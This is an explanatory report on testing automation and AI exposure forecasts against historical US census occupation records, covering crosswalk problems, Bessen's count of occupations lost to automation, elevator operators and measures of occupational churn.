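# Testing automation exposure forecasts against historical census records of occupations

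## Exposure forecasts and what census records can test

Automation exposure forecasts estimate how much of the work in each occupation a technology could do. Economists have made them for computer-controlled machines, for machine learning and, since 2023, for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The forecasts usually give each occupation a score. Many readers take a high score to mean that the job will soon disappear, a reading encouraged by the best-known forecast, in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk in 2013. US census records, which have listed people's occupations since 1850, are good material for checking whether high scores go together with later job losses.

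### One occupation and its tasks

A task is a unit of work activity that produces some output, such as reconciling a ledger. An occupation is a set of tasks that the same worker usually does and that statisticians count under one code. For example, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of present-day occupations, lists 28 tasks. Many involve only records, such as preparing trial balances, matching order forms with invoices, and reconciling bank transactions. Others involve cash, filing or the telephone. One of the 28, complying with government and company rules, is more a condition on how clerks do the other tasks than a separate task.

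An exposure score measures how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what a technology can do. The simplest score, mean exposure, is the average of the ratings for each task. If a rater decides that a language model could do 14 of a clerk's 28 tasks (each scored 1) and none of the others (each scored 0), the mean exposure is 0.5. This rating is invented, and real scoring methods differ a good deal in what "could do" means. The mean would also be 0.5 if the rater thought every task was half exposed, though the clerk's working day might change quite differently. Exposure concentration, the variance of exposure across the tasks, separates the two cases because it is 0.25 in the first and zero in the second.

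Scores also differ in where the ratings come from. Theoretical exposure is based on judgments of what the technology could do, while observed exposure is based on records of how people use an AI system. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes US employment projections, combined measures of both kinds in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026. Even observed exposure measures work only indirectly, because researchers start from AI conversations and match them to tasks, and a person who asks a chatbot to reconcile an account may not be a bookkeeper.

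Most bookkeeping has already been partially automated, meaning that machines do some of the occupation's tasks and people do the rest. According to BLS's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, software has automated many of the clerks' tasks, and the agency expects the remaining clerks to enter less data by hand and spend more time analyzing clients' books and giving advice. This is an example of reshaping, in which an occupation survives but its mix of tasks or skills changes. An occupation disappears when its employment falls to zero, or so low that the census stops counting the occupation separately.

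Occupations are probably reshaped more often than they disappear, though reshaping gets less attention. *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure*, from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, summarizes work by Enghin Atalay and three other economists on the shift from routine to nonroutine tasks since the 1960s. Most of that shift took place within occupations rather than through workers moving between them. The article gives the example of nursing, which required little or no training in the early twentieth century. Nurses today have medical training and different duties under the same title.

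### Three claims behind one score

Someone who calls bookkeeping "highly exposed to AI" may mean that a language model can do bookkeeping tasks, that employment of bookkeeping clerks will fall, or that the occupation will vanish. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main scoring methods and found no commonly accepted interpretation of the scores. A high score might mean that the occupation disappears, that it changes, or that its workers lose their jobs or have to retrain. BLS warns that its exposure category is not a forecast of employment, nor an estimate of how likely adoption is or how many workers AI will replace.

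It is fair to test the scores against employment because people act on them as forecasts of employment. BLS publishes its categories to help people plan careers, and a category with no bearing on future work would seem to be of little use for that.

One could test the claim about capability by giving a language model a few hundred real ledgers and measuring its errors and the time it saves. Employment records can't test this claim, because a model might pass such a trial years before any clerk lost a job, or without any clerk losing one. Firms' decisions also depend on costs, legal duties and habit. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, exposure scores contain no information on wages, prices, investment costs or how likely firms are to adopt the technology.

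Testing the claim about falling employment requires head counts from at least two dates, under the same definition of the occupation. Software's ability to do an occupation's tasks does not by itself mean that employment will fall. The number of clerks equals the amount of bookkeeping that customers buy multiplied by the labor each unit takes. When software halves the labor per set of books, the number of clerks halves if customers buy the same number of sets, but stays the same if lower prices lead twice as many small firms to buy bookkeeping. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, adds that work can also move between occupations, towards the one that the technology has made more productive, and so he holds that findings about tasks do not carry over simply to occupations. Complete automation implies a net loss of jobs in the occupation, while partial automation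 can raise or lower employment.

BLS projects a mild decline for the clerks, from 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035. That is a loss of about 6 percent in a decade when it expects total employment to grow by 3 percent. A shrinking occupation can still hire, and BLS expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. An occupation can also gain workers while its share of the workforce falls, so a forecast of "decline" is too vague to test until the forecaster specifies whether it means the number of workers or their share of the workforce.

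Predictions that an occupation will disappear are the hardest to test, because the census can drop an occupation's code while people still do the work. According to the Census Bureau's *About Occupation*, the bureau deleted 125 occupation codes and added 155 between 2010 and 2018, which took its list from 540 codes to 570. An analyst who finds a code missing therefore has to trace where its workers went and why. Bessen did this for the occupations on the 1950 census list and attributed only one disappearance to automation.

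### What a census records about work

Through 2000, the US census, taken every ten years, included detailed questions about work. In its last decades, these were on a "long form" that went to a sample of households. The annual American Community Survey now includes those questions instead. The 2000 form, reproduced in IPUMS USA's *Questionnaire Text*, had one line for the kind of work a person was doing and another for the person's "most important activities or duties". Software and clerks at the Census Bureau use such written answers to assign an occupation code. The standard data files contain this code rather than the written answers, along with details such as the person's age, sex and place of residence.

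The census records one main occupation for each person. Today, a man who keeps books for a garage in the mornings and drives a school bus for longer hours in the afternoons would count as a driver. Coverage has also changed over time, according to the documentation from IPUMS USA, the University of Minnesota archive that distributes the records. The 1850 occupation data cover only males aged 15 and over. The 1960 and 1970 files give an occupation for anyone who had worked in the preceding ten years, so a 1970 count of bookkeepers that isn't limited to people working at the time includes some who gave up bookkeeping in the early 1960s.

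Census records lack three kinds of information that would help researchers study automation. They do not list the tasks in each job, so a bookkeeper with a pen and a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet can sit under the same heading, and the head count does not show that the work has changed. They do not record which technologies a person's employer had adopted, or when, so researchers must get this from other sources. They also do not give the reason a job ended. If the number of bookkeepers falls, software may have taken over their work, but employers may also have given the same people a new title, or shop owners may have begun to keep their own books. Even a fall caused by software may involve no dismissals, if firms leave posts empty when people retire.

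The last of these gaps is the most serious, and newer data do not close it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* cautions that most studies linking AI exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from everything else that affects the economy. Similarly, a census count can show whether an occupation declined as forecast, but it cannot by itself establish that the technology caused the decline.

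Census records cover a much longer period than the data on AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and even the recent payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* run only to June 2026. Three and a half years is too short to distinguish a pause in hiring from the start of a long decline. With census records, researchers can follow an older technology from before its arrival until long after most firms had adopted it, and see how the affected occupations had been growing beforehand. They can also compare hundreds of occupations in each decade. However, this evidence concerns telephone exchanges and office computers, and AI may affect occupations differently.

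### What makes a score predictive

Predictive validity is how well a score fixed in advance forecasts a later outcome, compared with a simple alternative. The score has to be fixed in advance because a scorer who already knows the outcome could let it influence the score. This is hard to ensure for older technologies. Hardly anyone published exposure scores in 1900, so a researcher has to construct them now, while trying to use only what people could have known then.

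A test of exposure forecasts has to compare them with the outcome in dispute. Much of what is called validation in this field only checks whether scores agree with each other. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), for instance, has a section on "external validation" that reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between its own measure and an older AI exposure index across 193 occupations (1 would mean an identical ranking). This suggests that the two indices measure much the same thing, but both could still be useless for forecasting employment.

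As for the simple alternative, the natural one is the trend benchmark: the forecast that an occupation will go on growing or shrinking at its recent rate. Bookkeepers were already a falling share of US employment between 1970 and 2000, so a score from 2023 that marks them for decline has told nobody anything new. To earn credit it would have to improve on the trend. A common way to measure this is

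skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the score's forecast ÷ mean squared error of the trend forecast)

where the averages run over all occupations. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that merely equals the trend has 0, and a worse one is negative. Suppose that clerks' employment falls by 10 percent, that the trend pointed to a fall of 8 percent and the exposure score to a fall of 20. The score had the direction right, but its squared error is 100 against the trend's 4. A more generous contest compares the trend alone with the trend and the score together, since a forecaster is free to use both.

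Estimating the trend also requires a long run of data. O*NET OnLine gives 1,613,400 bookkeeping clerks for 2024, and BLS gives 1,532,400 for 2025. Some of that gap may come from revised estimates. Treating the gap as the trend and extending it to 2035 would produce a forecast loss of about 40 percent, whereas BLS expects a loss of 6 percent.

A link between exposure and later employment growth can be statistically significant but far too weak to give a useful forecast. A link is significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as strong, and with enough occupations even a very weak link qualifies. For example, a correlation of −0.15 across 271 occupations, the number that Bessen counts on the 1950 list, would easily pass the usual test, because chance would produce one that far from zero only about once in 75 tries. Yet exposure would account for only about 2 percent of the variation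 in growth. Someone who predicted that each high-exposure occupation would end up in the slower-growing half would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing by coin toss.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares a new exposure score with an established one, using records of AI use across 756 occupational groups. The new score has a correlation of 0.686 with recorded use, a statistically significant improvement over the established score's 0.640. On rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the occupations, the new score reaches 0.702 and the established one 0.701. The two scores therefore rank occupations by AI use about equally well, and neither type of correlation measures how well they predict employment.

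Any such test on historical data requires occupation codes that match across censuses, so the report covers matching them next. It then covers the occupations that disappeared, grew or changed, followed by the record of exposure scores and past forecasts. After that, it discusses language-model scores and the reasons AI might break the historical pattern.

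## Making census occupations comparable across decades

The Census Bureau has reorganized its classification of occupations at almost every census since 1850, so researchers who want to follow bookkeepers from 1900 to 2000 have to reconcile different lists. They do this with crosswalks, tables that convert one year's occupation codes into another's. According to IPUMS's *Occupation and Industry Variables*, a complete reconciliation is impossible, so every crosswalk assigns some people to the wrong occupation. These errors matter a great deal in a test of exposure scores, because a change of code can look like jobs being lost or created.

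### How the census lists changed

The Census Bureau overhauled its occupational classification in 1910, 1940, 1980 and 2000. Nineteenth-century lists classified people mainly by where they worked. According to IPUMS, they might record that someone was a railroad employee without giving a task or position, so a railroad's bookkeeper could be indistinguishable from its brakemen. In the early twentieth century the bureau began to classify people by the kind of work they did as well as where they worked, and the number of categories rose sharply. Clerical workers had their own heading on the 1910 list, but most of the other headings were still branches of the economy, such as trade and transportation. In 1940 the bureau adopted a scheme by Alba Edwards, one of its longtime researchers, which generally defined occupation by the kind of work and recorded a person's industry separately.

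Early changes in how occupations were defined may have weakened some historical results. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found a broadly consistent link between technology exposure and employment in every period except 1880–1920. They say the census classifications failed to capture these changes during that period.

The 1940 census also changed who counted as having an occupation. Earlier censuses included anyone who had been "gainfully employed" in the previous year, a vague standard for women, children and seasonal workers. From 1940 the main test was whether a person had worked for pay in a particular week. A fall in the number of farm laborers between 1930 and 1940 could therefore be partly due to the change in the question.

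Since 1980 the bureau has based its codes on the Standard Occupational Classification, a system that federal agencies share. The lists have also grown longer. Meyer and Osborne (2005), in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*, count 287 occupations on the 1950 list and 543 on the 2000 list. (Published counts vary a little, and Bessen's figure for 1950 is 271.)

Technology influences these revisions. Williams and Flood (2020) point out in *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes* that updates add detail about information technology jobs and reduce detail about occupations that machines have largely replaced. An occupation with a high exposure score may therefore be more likely than most to lose its code. If so, an analyst who treats missing codes as lost jobs will overestimate how well exposure scores predict job losses.

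### How IPUMS builds OCC1950

The IPUMS variable OCC1950 gives people in every census since 1850 an occupation code from the 1950 list. IPUMS chose 1950 because it was near the middle of the series, nearly all pre-1940 samples already used its codes, and many historians had worked with its categories.

For the censuses before 1940, staff at the University of Minnesota coded what the census takers had written directly into the 1950 list of occupations, without a crosswalk. According to IPUMS's *OCC1950*, the guide to the variable, they coded a laborer with no stated industry who lived with a farmer in 1850–1880 as a farm laborer. If a woman in 1860–1900 gave her occupation as "housekeeper" and was related to the head of the household, they coded her as keeping house, which is not an occupation. Both rules are sensible, but they make the counts of farm laborers and housekeepers depend partly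 on a modern guess.

The 1940 list was very similar to the 1950 one and took little judgment to convert. For 1960 onward, IPUMS had to work from the codes rather than the written answers. It used Census Bureau technical papers on double-coded samples, groups of people whose jobs the bureau's staff had coded under both the old list and the new one. These samples show how the people in each category on one list were distributed across the categories on the other. IPUMS then applied a plurality rule, which assigned everyone in a category to the category on the other list that contained the largest group of them.

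For example, the bureau found that 60 percent of people in the 1970 category "Archivists and curators" would have been classified as "Miscellaneous social scientists" in 1960, and the other 40 percent in a residual category of professional workers. Most people in the 1960 social scientist category would have had the same title in 1950. IPUMS therefore codes all archivists and curators as miscellaneous social scientists, including the 40 percent who would have been in the residual category.

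Later censuses need more steps, and the errors can build up. Suppose a crosswalk is right for 60 percent of people at each of two steps, and the second split is the same for everyone. Then only 36 percent of people followed the path that the crosswalk assigns to all of them. IPUMS assumes this kind of even split, and warns that codes from 1980 onward fit the 1950 list particularly badly.

The plurality rule can also put workers in clearly wrong occupations. IPUMS's *OCC2010*, the guide to a newer variable, gives the example of floor layers. Their 1970 category was merged into a general category of construction trades in 1980, which the bureau split into 18 categories in 2000. Highway maintenance was the largest of the 18, with about 20 percent of the workers. The plurality rule would have classified every floor layer as a highway maintenance worker, so IPUMS overrode it and assigned them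 to a category for carpet, floor and tile installers.

### Other ways to build a series

OCC1950 is the only IPUMS scheme that covers censuses before 1950, so a test of telephone switching or early office machines has to use it. Tests of computers and later technologies can use alternatives.

OCC1990 grew out of Meyer and Osborne's work at BLS, which combined the roughly 500 occupations on the 1990 list into 389 broader ones. Its main advantage is that occupations from any census since 1950 have to be matched across at most one of the two worst breaks, between 1970 and 1980 and between 1990 and 2000. It also has separate categories for software developers and computer systems analysts. The way it combines occupations is convenient for studying earnings but can hide an occupation's disappearance. Meyer (2010) explains in *Updated unified category system for 1960-2000 Census occupations* that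 where groups had to be combined, the scheme put people with others who served a similar function. Blacksmiths, who lost their own census code after 1970, would stay with other metalworkers as far as possible, so a researcher counting lost occupations would miss them.

OCC2010 also starts in 1950. It suits recent data best, since people in the 2010–2017 surveys keep their original codes, apart from some small categories that the bureau began to merge in 2012. Older censuses need more conversions and overrides.

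A stricter method is to keep only the occupations that have a usable code in every census. This avoids guessing where a missing group went, but it drops the occupations that appeared or vanished. It can therefore support a test of growth among lasting occupations, but not a test of disappearance. It also discards a lot of data. Meyer treated each occupation in each census from 1960 to 2000 as a cell, and found about 21 percent of the cells empty under OCC1950 and 15 percent under the 1990-based scheme. Some of those gaps come from new or vanished occupations, and others from the occupation lists themselves. After Meyer filled three gaps in the 1990-based scheme, 155 of the remaining 292 were in 1960, and only 11 were in 1980 and 1990 combined. This is roughly the pattern to expect if many gaps come from distance to the base year.

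### How a code change can look like a job loss

In a hypothetical example, one census counts 100,000 "records clerks". Before the next, the bureau splits the code in two, and the new census counts 66,000 "paper records clerks" and 44,000 "computer records clerks". All of them would have been records clerks on the old list, so the occupation has actually grown by 10 percent, to 110,000.

An analyst who looks only for matching titles finds no records clerks in the second census and reports that the occupation disappeared and two new ones appeared. Another analyst follows the old code to its larger successor, finds 66,000 people and reports a decline of 34 percent. To get the right answer, an analyst has to convert both new codes back to the old one and add their counts. If records clerks had a high exposure score, the false disappearance and the false decline would both look like evidence that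 the score worked.

Converting back to the older list does not always help. Suppose the new computer code had also taken in 50,000 people whom the old list called office machine operators. Most of the 94,000 people in the code would then be machine operators by the old definition, so the plurality rule would count them all as machine operators. Records clerks would again appear to drop to 66,000, and machine operators would appear to have grown sharply. The analyst could avoid this by splitting the code 44 to 50, the proportions found in a double-coded sample. That gives the right totals but does not identify which people belong in which occupation.

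Williams and Flood call a new code "contested" when it draws on more than one old code, and they found 38 contested codes among the 539 on the 2010 list. For some of these, the plurality rule misplaces almost nobody. They estimated, for example, that "Human resources workers" drew about 741,600 people from an older human resources category and only about 300 from supervisors of farming, fishing and forestry workers.

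Other cases in the real data are worse. In Meyer and Osborne's scheme, retail sales clerks fell to 3 percent of their former share of the workforce between 1970 and 1980, then grew almost sixteenfold between 1990 and 2000. These swings reflect changes in classification, not mass dismissals and rehiring. The 1960 census had a single category for statisticians and actuaries, and Meyer and Osborne assigned everyone in it to statisticians, the larger group. As a result, the occupation of actuary appears to have begun in the 1960s.

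A crosswalk can also make a declining occupation appear to persist. Elevator operators had their own code through 1990. For 2000, Meyer and Osborne matched them to a residual code, so a count of elevator operators based on that code would include people who did other work.

Residual categories, which the bureau labels "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.), absorb many small occupations. Midwives and chiropractors had separate codes in 1960 and 1970 but later shared one, so Meyer and Osborne put both under "Other health and therapy" throughout. They also moved a large 1970 category of retail sales workers to "Salespersons, n.e.c." The plurality rule would have classified all of these workers as car and boat sellers, the largest group under the 1980 codes at 37 percent. The broader label is accurate for everyone in the category but too general to match with a particular technology.

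Using the fixed 1950 list also makes it hard to see occupations that emerged later. The number of computer specialists rose from about 12,000 in 1960 to about 2.5 million in 2000, but the list has no code for them. Meyer and Osborne note that it does not separate computer programming from electrical engineering or mathematical science. Some of the growth of computing therefore appears as growth in older professions, and a researcher looking for jobs that computers created would miss computer specialists.

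Some changes are too large for any plausible recoding to explain. Farmers and farm laborers, for example, fell from about 33 percent of US employment in 1910 to 1.2 percent in 2000. But recoding can distort the shares of even broad occupational groups. A report from the Mumford Center, an urban research center, cautions that the 2000 codes classify a larger number of detailed occupations as managerial or professional, so that group's 1990 and 2000 shares are not comparable without an adjustment.

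### Checking for classification errors

A simple check is to look for jumps at the years when the list of occupations changed. Meyer and Osborne calculated how each occupation's share of the workforce, average earnings and spread of earnings changed in each decade from 1960 to 2000. The table gives the largest rise in workforce share in each decade, as a multiple of the share at the start of the decade.

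| Decade | OCC1950 | 1990-based scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 10.7 | 25.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 7.7 | 109.9 |
| 1980–1990 | 2.9 | 10.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 12.0 | 69.3 |

The bureau's 1980 and 1990 lists were nearly identical, and the jumps are smallest between those two years under both schemes. This suggests that many of the larger jumps come from reclassification. The largest jumps are bigger under the 1990-based scheme, probably in part because its categories are smaller and more numerous. Meyer and Osborne still judge that the two schemes perform similarly overall.

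A jump can also be real, so it helps to compare several measures. Under OCC1950, the share of boarding-house keepers fell by 79 percent in the 1960s, while their average earnings more than tripled, the largest rise of any occupation on the list. Demand for boarding houses may well have collapsed, but the rise in earnings suggests that the category also came to cover different people.

Double-coded samples allow a more direct check. One file covers 122,141 people whose jobs have both 1970 and 1980 codes, and another holds 102,181 records with both 1990 and 2000 codes. Meyer used them to predict individual people's codes from details such as age, sex, earnings and industry. For the 1970 category of cleaners, the predictions agreed with the bureau's staff 88 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent if everyone had received the most common code. For payroll workers, the predictions agreed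 89 percent of the time, which is no better than calling everyone a clerk, since 90 percent of them were clerks. But the predictions keep the supervisors in the count. Meyer also warns of circular results. If a researcher uses earnings to decide who was a supervisor, a later finding that supervisors earned more will partly reflect that choice.

Researchers can also repeat the test under a second scheme. The collapse of retail sales clerks would not appear under OCC1950, in which no occupation lost much more than 90 percent of its share in the 1970s. But agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same Census Bureau crosswalks. A stronger test would use only decades in which the list of occupations barely changed, 1940–1950 and 1980–1990, and check whether exposure scores predict growth as well there as in decades when the list changed substantially.

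When an occupation seems to have vanished, the surest way to check whether it was only renamed or merged into a broader category is still to trace it by hand, as Bessen did.

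## Counting the occupations that disappeared, and why

Bessen followed the 271 occupations on the 1950 census list to 2010. Many had disappeared by then, but he attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. The result still comes up in arguments about AI. Charter, a publication about work, presented it as part of Bessen's case for optimism when it interviewed him. The finding is correct under Bessen's definitions, but it depends heavily on what counts as an occupation, a disappearance and automation.

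### How Bessen made the count

Bessen used the IPUMS crosswalks between the 1950 occupation list and the 1990 and 2010 lists. He looked at every case in which a 1950 occupation had a new name or had become part of a broader category, to avoid counting recoded occupations as lost ones.

A case in *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017), a report for the technology think tank ITIF, shows why this step matters. In the report's IPUMS data, the number of decorators and window dressers grew for at least 70 years up to 1960, then dropped to zero in 1970. But the historical tables in the US Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* show about 72,000 of them in 1970, up from 53,000 in 1960.

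Bessen found several causes for the disappearances. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because fewer people wanted the service, and telegraph operators lost their customers because the technology had become obsolete. He counts neither as automation, which he defines as a machine taking over a task or reducing the human labor it needs.

Bessen also excludes self-service from automation. An airline ticket kiosk moves work from the ticket agent to the traveler, which he argues doesn't necessarily reduce the labor per ticket. He makes this distinction because he wanted to know whether computers cause large job losses overall. Automation might, since it cuts the labor needed for the same output, but he sees no particular reason why self-service or obsolescence would.

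These findings depend on Bessen's own judgment of each case. The passage reporting the count names three of the vanished occupations and gives no totals by cause, so readers cannot check how he classified them. In a 2016 column, he put the size of the list at 270 occupations and wrote more cautiously that "it appears" that automation had eliminated only one.

Some press reports give totals by cause. The Newser article *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950* (Harthorne, 2017) reports that 32 occupations disappeared through loss of demand and five through obsolete technology. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* has the same text. Newser credits Quartz, but the text of Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US* contains neither number. Both may come from a chart in a shorter Quartz item, *Since the 1950s,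 just one profession out of 270 has disappeared*. The chart appears under a question about what happened to the 1950 occupations.

These numbers are secondhand at best and good only for rough arithmetic. If they are right, 38 of 270 occupations, or about one in seven, disappeared in 60 years. "Only one" therefore counts the occupations that disappeared for a particular cause, and it would be badly wrong as a count of all the census occupations that disappeared.

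### Elevator operators

There were few elevator operators until the 1880s, when cheaper high-strength steel made tall buildings and passenger elevators practical. The table shows US Census Bureau employment figures, in thousands, for elevator operators and three other occupations that shrank. The figures cover people aged 14 and over, except in the 1970 column, which covers people aged 16 and over.

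| Occupation | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators | 13 | 25 | 41 | 68 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 37 |
| Telegraph operators | 56 | 66 | 75 | 68 | 42 | 36 | 21 | 13 |
| Boardinghouse keepers | 71 | 165 | 133 | 144 | 74 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| Household laundresses | 280 | 513 | 375 | 344 | 203 | 76 | 41 | 12 |

Accounts differ on when the automatic elevator arrived. Harthorne, citing the broadcaster NPR, dates it to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it. Atkinson and Wu say the Otis company developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s. By either account, the number of elevator operators kept growing for decades after a machine could do the job. The number then fell by 21 percent in the 1950s and 52 percent in the 1960s.

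Atkinson and Wu find essentially no elevator operators left by 1990, about 70 years after the date they give for the technology. A few expensive buildings still had them, and the US House of Representatives had staffed elevators until the mid-1990s.

Passengers' unease may explain part of the delay. New buildings probably contributed too, because their staffed elevators created more jobs for operators. Owners may also have seen little point in replacing a manual elevator that still worked.

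The delay creates a problem for anyone who reads exposure as a forecast, because an exposure score doesn't specify when jobs will be lost. Suppose an analyst in 1930 had rated elevator operators as highly exposed and predicted heavy job losses. Over the next 20 years, the number of operators rose by 43 percent, twice as fast as the workforce. The same prediction made in 1950 would have looked excellent by 1970, and it would have easily beaten the trend benchmark because the occupation had been growing. Yet the exposure score could have been the same in both years.

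The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. In Atkinson and Wu's IPUMS data, the 1950 peak is 114,473 operators, about 18 percent above the bureau's figure. The sources differ more on telegraph operators, who lost 18,376 jobs in the 1940s according to Atkinson and Wu but only about 6,000 in the bureau's series.

### How the count changes under other definitions

A looser definition of disappearance can only raise the count. Bessen's definition already allowed some remaining employment, since elevator operators still existed when the census stopped listing them separately. The Census Bureau drops an occupation from its list when it considers the occupation too small, and that judgment depends partly on how the bureau designs the list.

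Counting an occupation as gone once it has shrunk by 90 percent would be a more consistent rule, and it would add occupations that nearly disappeared but kept their census code. By 1970, the number of household laundresses had already fallen by 84 percent from its 1950 level, boardinghouse keepers by 77 percent and telegraph operators by 64 percent, compared with 62 percent for elevator operators.

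An analyst who counts an occupation as gone after a 90 percent decline also has to choose whether to measure the number of workers or their share of the workforce. Farmers and farm laborers lost about 96 percent of their share of employment between 1910 and 2000. But total employment more than tripled, so the number of people in farming fell by only about 88 percent, and farming would count as gone only if the analyst measured share. This choice could affect the results more than all the small occupations together, because farming still employed about 7 million people in 1950, roughly 70 times as many as elevator operators, and machinery was a main cause of its decline.

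A broader definition of automation would raise the count as well. Including occupations lost to obsolete technology would raise it from one to six, if the press figures are right. Including self-service could raise it further, depending on how many of the occupations that "lost demand" did so because customers used machines to do the work themselves. Atkinson and Wu link the decline of household workers to vacuum cleaners and washing machines, which let families do their own cleaning. Bessen's definitions class this as self-service, even though machines replaced the workers' labor.

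The count would also fall to zero if elevators were classed with ticket kiosks as self-service, because automation would then have eliminated none of the 271 occupations. Atkinson and Wu call the machine that replaced elevator operators a "self-service elevator", and passengers did take over part of the job when they began to press the buttons. Bessen's label of automation is still defensible, because machinery took over the harder work of stopping the car level with the floor.

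The right definition for testing exposure scores depends on what the scores are supposed to forecast. A score built from tasks would probably have rated telegraph operators low in 1900, because the telephone gave customers another way to communicate rather than automating the operators' work of sending messages in code. If the score is supposed to forecast job loss from any cause, telegraph operators count as a miss. They do not count if it is supposed to forecast only automation, but the test then leaves out one of the main ways technology ends occupations.

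More detailed job titles would raise the count much more. In the 1940s tens of thousands of boys and young men set up the pins in bowling alleys, until the manufacturer AMF developed a machine to do it. This looks like a clearer case of complete automation than the elevator. But pinsetters had no heading of their own on the 1950 list, so the loss of their job did not remove an occupation from it. They probably fell under "Attendants, recreation and amusement", which had 66,000 workers in 1950 and more in 1970.

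Atkinson and Wu also list 13 job titles from the record industry of 1939, including the sieve gyrator, who sifted crushed shellac for making records. Few if any people do that job now, mainly because the product changed. Counting titles like these would also overstate how many occupations disappeared whenever a job was only renamed.

New job titles also suggest that work changed a good deal more than a list of 271 census occupations can show. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), in *New Frontiers*, used eight decades of new census job titles to estimate that most current employment is in job tasks added since 1940. They tracked titles that appeared, so their estimate does not count those that vanished.

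A different start year could raise or lower the count. If the count started in 1990, elevator operators would already be gone and the total might be zero. An earlier start would include more of the decline of hand work. The number of milliners, who make and trim women's hats, fell from 100,000 in 1910 to 13,000 in 1950 and 2,000 in 1970, but the figures do not show whether factories or fashion contributed more to the decline. The number of household laundresses fell 85 percent between 1910 and 1950, before Bessen's period began.

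Counting from 1900 would also require the original census lists, because OCC1950 has no separate code for an occupation that vanished before 1950 and would leave out the cases the analyst wants to find. A later end year would require tracing each code that the Census Bureau has deleted since 2010. A count of vanished occupations can also miss large recent losses. The number of travel agents fell from 180,000 around 2000 to just over 90,000 in 2015, but the count would not include them because the occupation still existed.

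Bessen's count is nearly useless for comparing exposure scores because it includes only one occupation eliminated by automation. Someone who predicted in 1950 that automation would eliminate none of the 271 occupations on the list would have been right about 270 of them. Even a perfect score would have been right about only one more. Measuring how much each occupation grew or shrank allows a much more informative test.

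### How fast the mix of occupations changed

Economists summarize these gains and losses with an index called churn. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, take the change in each occupation group's share of employment over a decade, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, and add up the results:

churn = Σ |share at end of decade − share at start|

For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, while business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the churn index. Because any share of employment that one group loses goes to other groups, the index counts each shift twice. Half the index is the smallest share of the workforce that would have to change groups to restore the old mix.

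Atkinson and Wu compare each occupation's growth with the growth of total jobs. If an occupation grows by 4 percent while total jobs grow by 10 percent, a gap equal to 6 percent of the occupation's original jobs counts as churn. They add up the gaps for all occupations, again ignoring whether each is positive or negative, and divide by total jobs at the start of the decade. For the same list of occupations, the result equals Deming and colleagues' index multiplied by (1 + g), where g is the growth rate of total jobs.

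This multiplier makes the nineteenth century look more turbulent, because the labor force then grew by more than 40 percent every decade. Atkinson and Wu find churn of about 60 percent in the 1850s, using the 1950 list. Without the multiplier, it would be at most about 43 percent, still much higher than in recent decades. Their figures stay above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980, then drop to around 20 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and 14 percent in the 2000s.

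Atkinson and Wu also report churn of only 6 percent for 2010–2015 and describe recent levels as the lowest in American history, but this figure covers five years, while the others cover ten or more. Doubling it gives about 12 percent for a full decade, close to the level of the 2000s. With the 2010 list of occupations, the same calculation gives 20 percent, slightly above the 18 percent for the 2000s. Their data support a long decline in churn, but it's doubtful that the decline continued after 2010.

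Deming and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with 20 broad occupation groups since 1880. They find the most change between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as automobiles replaced railroads. They find the least change between 1990 and 2017. Broad groups are less affected by changes in the census codes, but they hide any movement within a group. Both studies use IPUMS data, so they are not fully independent.

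The period of slow occupational change may have ended. Deming and colleagues find much faster change after the pandemic, though some of the declines began before it. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million. Office and administrative support occupations lost 22 percent of their employment share between 2012 and 2022. Nearly all of these declines came before ChatGPT was released, and Deming and colleagues say they leave open how much of the recent change was a temporary response to COVID-19.

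Churn includes changes from every cause, so Atkinson and Wu judged by hand whether technology was responsible for each occupation's rise or fall. They attributed the first automobile repair jobs in the 1910s to technology, but the mid-century growth in those jobs to higher incomes and suburban life. On this basis, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade from 1850 to 2010. Crediting technology with more of the later growth would raise the number of jobs created, perhaps by enough to reverse the result in some decades. Their finding that total employment grew anyway does not depend on these judgments.

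### Why large declines produce few disappearances

Farming accounts for much of the churn in the historical record, but it never came close to disappearing. According to Deming and colleagues, farmers and farm laborers made up more than 40 percent of workers in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970. Their share fell by about a quarter per decade on average. A share that shrinks by a constant proportion never reaches zero. At farming's rate, a group with 40 percent of the workforce would need about 190 years to shrink to 0.16 percent, the peak share of elevator operators.

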